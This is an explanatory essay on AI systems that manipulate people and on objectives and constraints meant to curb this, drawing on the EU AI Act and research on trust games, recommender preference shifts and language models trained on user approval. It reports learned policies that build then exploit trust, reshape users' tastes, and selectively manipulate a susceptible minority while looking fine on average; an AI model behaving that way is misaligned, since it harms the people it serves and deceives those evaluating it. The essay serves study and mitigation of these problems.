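- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
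- As a result, someone takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

The Act's introduction adds that the company behind the system need not have intended the harm. The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear for a technique that emerged in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written before the Act was adopted, interprets the word through incentive, intent and covertness. On this reading, a systematic pattern can be purposeful even if the system doesn't reason as a person does. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designer's aims, the product's purpose or foreseeable effects. Deception is easy to foresee if a designer rewards a planner whenever people return more and allows it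 to send false reports.

A well-intentioned planner could therefore fall under the ban. Suppose it manages water for a group of farmers and falsely tells one of them that the reservoir is nearly empty. He does not irrigate his field and loses his crop, while the others gain more than he loses. The planner has deceived him into a decision that caused him significant harm, and the article has no exception for harm that benefits more people.

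If the same lie had saved everyone's crop, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because nobody would have suffered significant harm. Susser and colleagues would still call the lie manipulation. The bot in the prisoner's dilemma is also unlikely to meet the harm condition, since little money was at stake. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Outside research, a separate rule, which applies even without harm, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

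Small losses are harder to judge. A feed that wastes ten minutes of someone's evening hasn't done significant harm, but ten minutes every evening adds up to about 60 hours a year. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such harm can add up to years of mindless scrolling. Even then, the ban would apply only if the feed used a prohibited technique and that technique caused the lost time. Causation is hard to prove when people also use the feed because they enjoy it.

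## Objectives and constraints that reduce manipulation

Even when the law forbids a company's system to do certain things to people, training determines what the system learns to do. The designer can influence this by changing the objective, the limits on how the planner may pursue it, and what people know and can refuse.

### The same learner with two rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether the objective changes how a learned policy influences people. They used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of it to repay. People played the investor, and the learned policy, a neural network, played the trustee. It could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

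The researchers first had 232 people play with a trustee that apparently chose at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. A network fitted to their choices then served as a virtual investor, and the researchers trained two trustees against it. The selfish trustee's reward in each round was the amount it kept. The fair trustee got no reward until the end of the game, when it received

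−|trustee's total earnings − investor's total earnings|.

New participants earned a cent for every unit. Of these, 209 played with the selfish trustee and 155 with the fair one. The selfish trustee earned significantly more than the fair one, but the gap between the trustee's earnings and the participant's was significantly smaller with the fair trustee. The selfish trustee began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair trustee repaid more, and people's investments rose over the game. Both trustees learned from the same virtual investor by the same method, so these results are good evidence that the difference in reward caused the difference in behavior.

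It doesn't show that the fair trustee used honest means. An investor who sends fewer than 5 units ends the round ahead even if the trustee repays nothing. Yet in early rounds the fair trustee made large repayments to such investors, which widened the gap. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that the fair trustee, like the selfish one, was building trust, so that people would invest enough for it to even out the totals later.

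Suppose an investor sends 2 units and keeps 18, so the trustee receives 6. If the trustee repays 3, the gap between them in that round grows from 12 to 18. But the repayment leads the investor to send 10 units in the next round, and the trustee keeps all 30 that it receives. After two rounds, she has 31 units and the trustee has 33. If the trustee had repaid nothing and she had sent 2 units both times, she would have had 36 and the trustee 12. The trustee's score is almost perfect even though it gained her trust, broke it and left her 5 units worse off.

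The fair reward also doesn't measure how much the players earn in total. If the investor sends 5 units every round and gets nothing back, each player ends with 150. If she sends all 20 and gets half of the tripled amount back, each ends with 300, but both games receive the highest possible score.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an assistant with an explicitly harmful objective. The assistant learned to predict how the members of a human team would come to trust one another and the assistant, and used these predictions to lead the team into bad decisions. A model of trust can therefore be used for a harmful objective as well as a fair one.

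### Why planning ahead can reward changing people

A recommender shows a woman one post a day and gets a point for every click. On half the days she wants to read about cooking, and on the other half about science. The recommender can't predict which, so either kind of post gets a click with probability 0.5. A political quarrel gets a click with probability 0.4, but seeing one raises her probability of clicking on another the next day to 0.8.

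| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery or science on both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quarrels on both days | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A recommender that plans for one day shows cooking or science. One that plans for two days shows quarrels, because they make a user's hard-to-predict clicks easy to predict. Over 30 days, if the user's new taste lasts, showing quarrels scores 23.6 and the alternative scores 15. The recommender changes the user's tastes even though it wasn't instructed to and its reward doesn't include them.

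*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same incentive in a news service scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The service can raise its score by learning to predict its readers better, but also by changing what they like or driving away the ones who are hard to predict. In the paper's simulation, seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are among real readers.

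### Which of a person's preferences should count

At first the woman doesn't want to read quarrels, but by the second day she does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's way of judging outcomes can change, including through the system's actions.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Afterwards he rates it at +100. If each action counts according to how Bob feels at the time, and leaving him alone is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system should therefore convert him whenever it plans for more than two rounds. The result changes with the choice of preferences:

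| Preferences that count | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Rewards profitable changes |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even with a horizon of one round | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
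| All those he could come to have, each compared with doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Relying on initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and remain one, even though by then he would rate every round at −10.

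The designer could also treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those a person would have with better information, but someone then has to decide what those preferences are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They don't conclude that designers should give up, since people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles every case.

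### Training on users' approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to counting only a person's final preferences, because the answer can affect the rating it gets, for example through flattery or hidden information.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, they learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

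A model can raise its average rating by manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose everyone rates honest answers 7, while the susceptible 2% of users rate a manipulative answer 9 and the rest rate it 3. Manipulating everyone lowers the average rating to 3.12, but manipulating only the susceptible users raises it to 7.04. A company that tracked the average would hardly notice the increase of 0.04, and if it tested the model on typical users, it would find nothing wrong.

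Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible. It does show that training can produce a harmful strategy even if the strategy doesn't work on most users.

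### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to reward the policy only for the current round, so that it gains nothing from changing people to get more reward in later rounds. In the example above, this alone makes the recommender show cookery or science.

This also prevents the policy from making worthwhile investments. A common-pool planner that optimized only for the current round would score highest by giving all 200 units to a player who returns nothing, which would end the game.

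A short horizon also fails to prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust the service less. Only a recommender that takes the later effect into account has a reason to avoid it. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive to change people in some ways while creating an incentive to change them in others, so no length is safe in general.

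A designer may also fail to make the horizon short. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, so a learner with a one-round horizon should defect, and ordinary learners with that horizon did. Cooperating throughout is better in the long run, because it earns 0 a round instead of −0.5. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These learners often cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. Selection favoured learners that had cooperated earlier, because they were collecting the benefits when it took place.

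A company could make this mistake without noticing. If it trains a recommender on today's clicks but keeps whichever version has the most users after a month, it is still optimizing over a long horizon through its choice of version.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner received the benefit of its earlier cooperation. Cooperation fell to nearly its normal level in most versions of the test, but the method didn't work well in the simulated news service.

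### Penalties for changing preferences

Another approach keeps the long horizon and charges the policy for the changes it causes. If θₜ stands for a person's preferences in round *t*, and θₜ⁰ for what they would have been without the policy, the objective becomes

Σ *r*ₜ − λ Σ *d*(θₜ, θₜ⁰),

where *d* measures the distance between the two and λ sets the price of a change. In the two-day example, the woman's probability of clicking on a quarrel rises by 0.4, so quarrels score 1.2 − 0.4λ. They lose to cookery when λ is more than 0.5. But with λ = 0.6, a recommender that plans for 30 days still prefers quarrels, because the small cost of the first day matters less as the days go by. In this case, λ has to be at least 0.75 to work for every horizon.

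Micah Carroll and others proposed a method of this kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They used records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then penalised shifts outside a range that the designer considered safe. They tested the method on simulated users. With real users, the penalty is only as accurate as the prediction, because nobody can observe their preferences, θₜ, directly.

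Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest fixed limits instead of a penalty, restricting how much preferences can change in total and in any single step. Their formula compares expected preferences, so it can miss changes that leave the average the same. If a policy is equally likely to move someone's opinion from 5 to 2 or 8 on a ten-point scale, the expected opinion is still 5 and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distribution of possible opinions would detect this influence.

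Choosing a baseline is harder in groups. If a planner keeps reciprocators from turning into free riders, a penalty based on what would have happened without the planner counts this as induced change. The designer could instead use the players' initial dispositions as the baseline, but the penalty would then apply to people's ordinary development.

### Ignoring gains from changed preferences

The objective can also leave out whatever the policy gains by changing people, without charging it for the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a general form of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). In the version that Carroll and colleagues describe, the system scores each round with the preferences a person would have had if it had done nothing:

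Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no intervention) × R_θ(round *t*),

where R_θ is the reward as someone with preferences θ would judge it. The second quarrel in the example is then worth 0.4, as it would have been to the woman before, and the two quarrels score 0.8. The recommender shows cookery or science, and nobody has to choose λ.

The policy may still change people by accident. If she clicked on quarrels with probability 0.6 from the beginning, the recommender would show them to get those clicks, and her tastes would still shift. Krueger and colleagues see some advantage in allowing this, because a system with a reason to preserve people's preferences might try to stop them from learning from good arguments.

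The method would destroy cooperation if it were applied too broadly. The selfish trustee in the trust game repaid money only because repayments raised later investments. If training had credited it only with the investments people would have made anyway, it would have repaid nothing from the first round onward. Reciprocity works by changing what the other player does next, so the designer has to decide which effects on people shouldn't count. It seems reasonable to exclude false beliefs and changes in tastes but to include informed responses to incentives, although that distinction requires a view about what manipulation is.

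### Limits on each member's loss

A designer can require that no member ends up much worse off than without the planner:

U_i(with the planner) ≥ U_i(without it) − ε, for every member *i*,

where U_i is the member's payoff and ε the largest acceptable loss. The strictest objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison is similar, except that it protects every set of preferences one person might have instead of every member of a group.

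An investor who never sends anything ends the trust game with 200 units. If she sends everything in every round, there are 600 units to divide. Guaranteeing her at least 200 prevents the trustee from taking all 600, but the trustee can still keep 400. The guarantee limits how much someone can lose through manipulation, but it doesn't prevent manipulation that leaves everyone better off, such as the lie about an empty pool in the previous section.

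A guarantee on average earnings doesn't protect each person. If nine investors end with 230 units and one ends with 20, their average is 209, which satisfies a guarantee of 200. The tenth investor is in the position of the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' study. The designer would have to check the results separately for different kinds of people, including kinds that are rare in the training data.

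With ε = 0, the limit also rules out any tax that leaves someone poorer. A larger ε allows some redistribution but also some exploitation.

### Restricted actions and information

A planner that can't report the size of a pool can't lie about it. The planner that McKee and colleagues trained could only recommend changes to links between players, so it couldn't make threats, impose fines or make false statements. The same limit kept it from explaining its recommendations or giving truthful warnings.

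Harmless-looking actions can still steer people. In another of Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. A neural network assigned the rewards in advance, aiming to get people to choose one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants nevertheless chose the target 70% of the time. The network had mostly placed the other square's rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom saw those rewards.

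Withholding information about individuals doesn't fully prevent manipulation either. In a third experiment, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. When a network chose the order of the shapes without observing anything the person did, people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the experiment with the squares, steering was less effective when the network was trained on a less accurate model of people. A network trained on a simple learning formula got virtual players modelled on people to choose the target 58% of the time, while one trained on those virtual players achieved 76%. Designers want accurate virtual players because they produce better planners, but that accuracy also makes it easier to exploit people.

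### Disclosure

The earlier experiment with bots found that disclosure can reduce cooperation, and newer evidence supports this. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on a study of five games in which participants cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish, and both sides earned less as a result. In the Stag Hunt, participants were more likely to play safe by not cooperating.

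Part of this loss may arise because people are told that a machine is involved but not what its objective is. An investor who knows that the trustee is rewarded for equal totals has a reason to send more, while one who knows that it is rewarded for its own earnings has a reason to send less, especially in the last round. Researchers could test this by announcing each trustee's reward to half of the participants. Full disclosure might then lead to a large loss for a selfish policy but only a small one for a fair policy.

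People also need to be able to believe what a company tells them about its system. George, Iyer and colleagues claim in *Attractor Inversion* to have built the first practical method for detecting whether a reward schedule covertly steers people. It models human choices with very small neural networks, which are easier to inspect than the usual ones. If the method proves reliable on real services, an outside auditor could use it to check a company's account of its own system.

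### Refusal and exit

Players in the network game could refuse any recommendation. But a planner rewarded for acceptance can still learn to target the players who find it hardest to refuse, so the designer should leave the acceptance rate out of the objective.

Investors in the trust game could also refuse in any round by sending nothing. The selfish trustee still exploited them, because its early repayments gave them a reason to continue. An investor who stops after the first bad repayment can lose at most 20 units in that round. But the option to refuse deters exploitation only while the policy could lose investment in later rounds, so it doesn't protect investors in the last round.

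Leaving altogether is a stronger protection, though less so for someone whose friends all use the same platform. Letting users take their contacts and messages to another service would make leaving easier, and letting a group decide together would help when nobody wants to leave first.

### A rule in place of the policy

In the studies of the common-pool and network planners, short rules did about as well as the neural networks. Such rules can also limit manipulation because they use less information about people. A rule that uses only two people's last choices and the round number can't single out someone who is lonely or easily flattered, whereas a network with access to everyone's history might. People can also read the rule and object to it before it takes effect.

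A simple rule can leave out things the network had learned, such as how to treat people in unusual positions. It is also easier to exploit, because players can work out the least they have to do to satisfy it. A simple rule can still be dishonest. "Always tell the players that the pool is empty" is simple, but it would be acceptable only if the players knew about it, and then it wouldn't work.

### Changes that people want

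One objection to all these remedies is that every social arrangement changes people, and some of the changes are welcome. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the recommender shows beginners' guitar lessons instead of quarrels. The woman has little interest in the lessons on the first day and a good deal on the second. Most people would be glad to have found a new hobby, yet a penalty on induced change treats the lessons and the quarrels alike. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the system's influence on Bob can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers don't.

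Kanwal and Tran accept the objection. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they point to schools and public health campaigns, which exist partly to change what people want. Their reply is that people also have preferences about how they change, which they call meta-preferences. A system should treat these as limits on what it may do while it tries to improve people's lives. They propose five:

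- Inner coherence: the system doesn't set people's urges against their longer-term commitments.
- Reflective endorsement: people approve, looking back, of how things went.
- Bounded influence: preferences don't shift too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: people's factual beliefs don't become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unclear what people want, the system keeps their options open.

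Reflective endorsement can't do the work alone, since Bob approves of his conversion once he is a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity covers his case better. It requires that

E[error of a belief in the next round] ≤ its error now

for every factual belief that affects what a person wants. If the theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks this rule however happy they make him. So does the lie about the empty pool, which objectives based on payoffs couldn't exclude. The requirement can also catch influence that involves no false statement. When the selfish trustee repays generously in order to stop later, the investor's forecast of the next repayment becomes less accurate.

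Guitar lessons would stay within the limits if the woman learns at a reasonable pace and is still pleased afterwards, so the limits separate the two cases better than a penalty on change does. But *Constructive Alignment* is a theoretical proposal, and Kanwal and Tran do not say how to measure each quantity or how strict to make each limit. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway gives the wrong answer for someone with an addiction, who may need a large change. A system could also influence the meta-preferences. For example, someone who has come to enjoy being surprised by a feed may stop minding what it does to her.

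Asking people in advance how they want to be influenced is one protection against manipulation. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it for fast food. Her first instruction deserves weight because it is evidence of how she wants to be influenced, and she gave it before the assistant could affect her. But it shouldn't bind her forever, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons of her own. The assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask her to wait a day before cancelling it.

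In a group, one member's meta-preferences can conflict with another's interests. A defector in the network game may not want anyone to turn her into a cooperator, while her cooperating neighbours lose money on their links to her. Her wish is a good reason for the planner not to deceive her or try to influence her when she is most tired. It is a weaker reason against an announced rule that gives cooperators more links, since her neighbours needn't keep losing money because of her choice. Before the game, members could agree on which methods the planner may use, such as public rules and accurate information, and forbid it to time its actions to exploit anyone's weaknesses. They could agree on this even if they disagree about how cooperative each of them should become.
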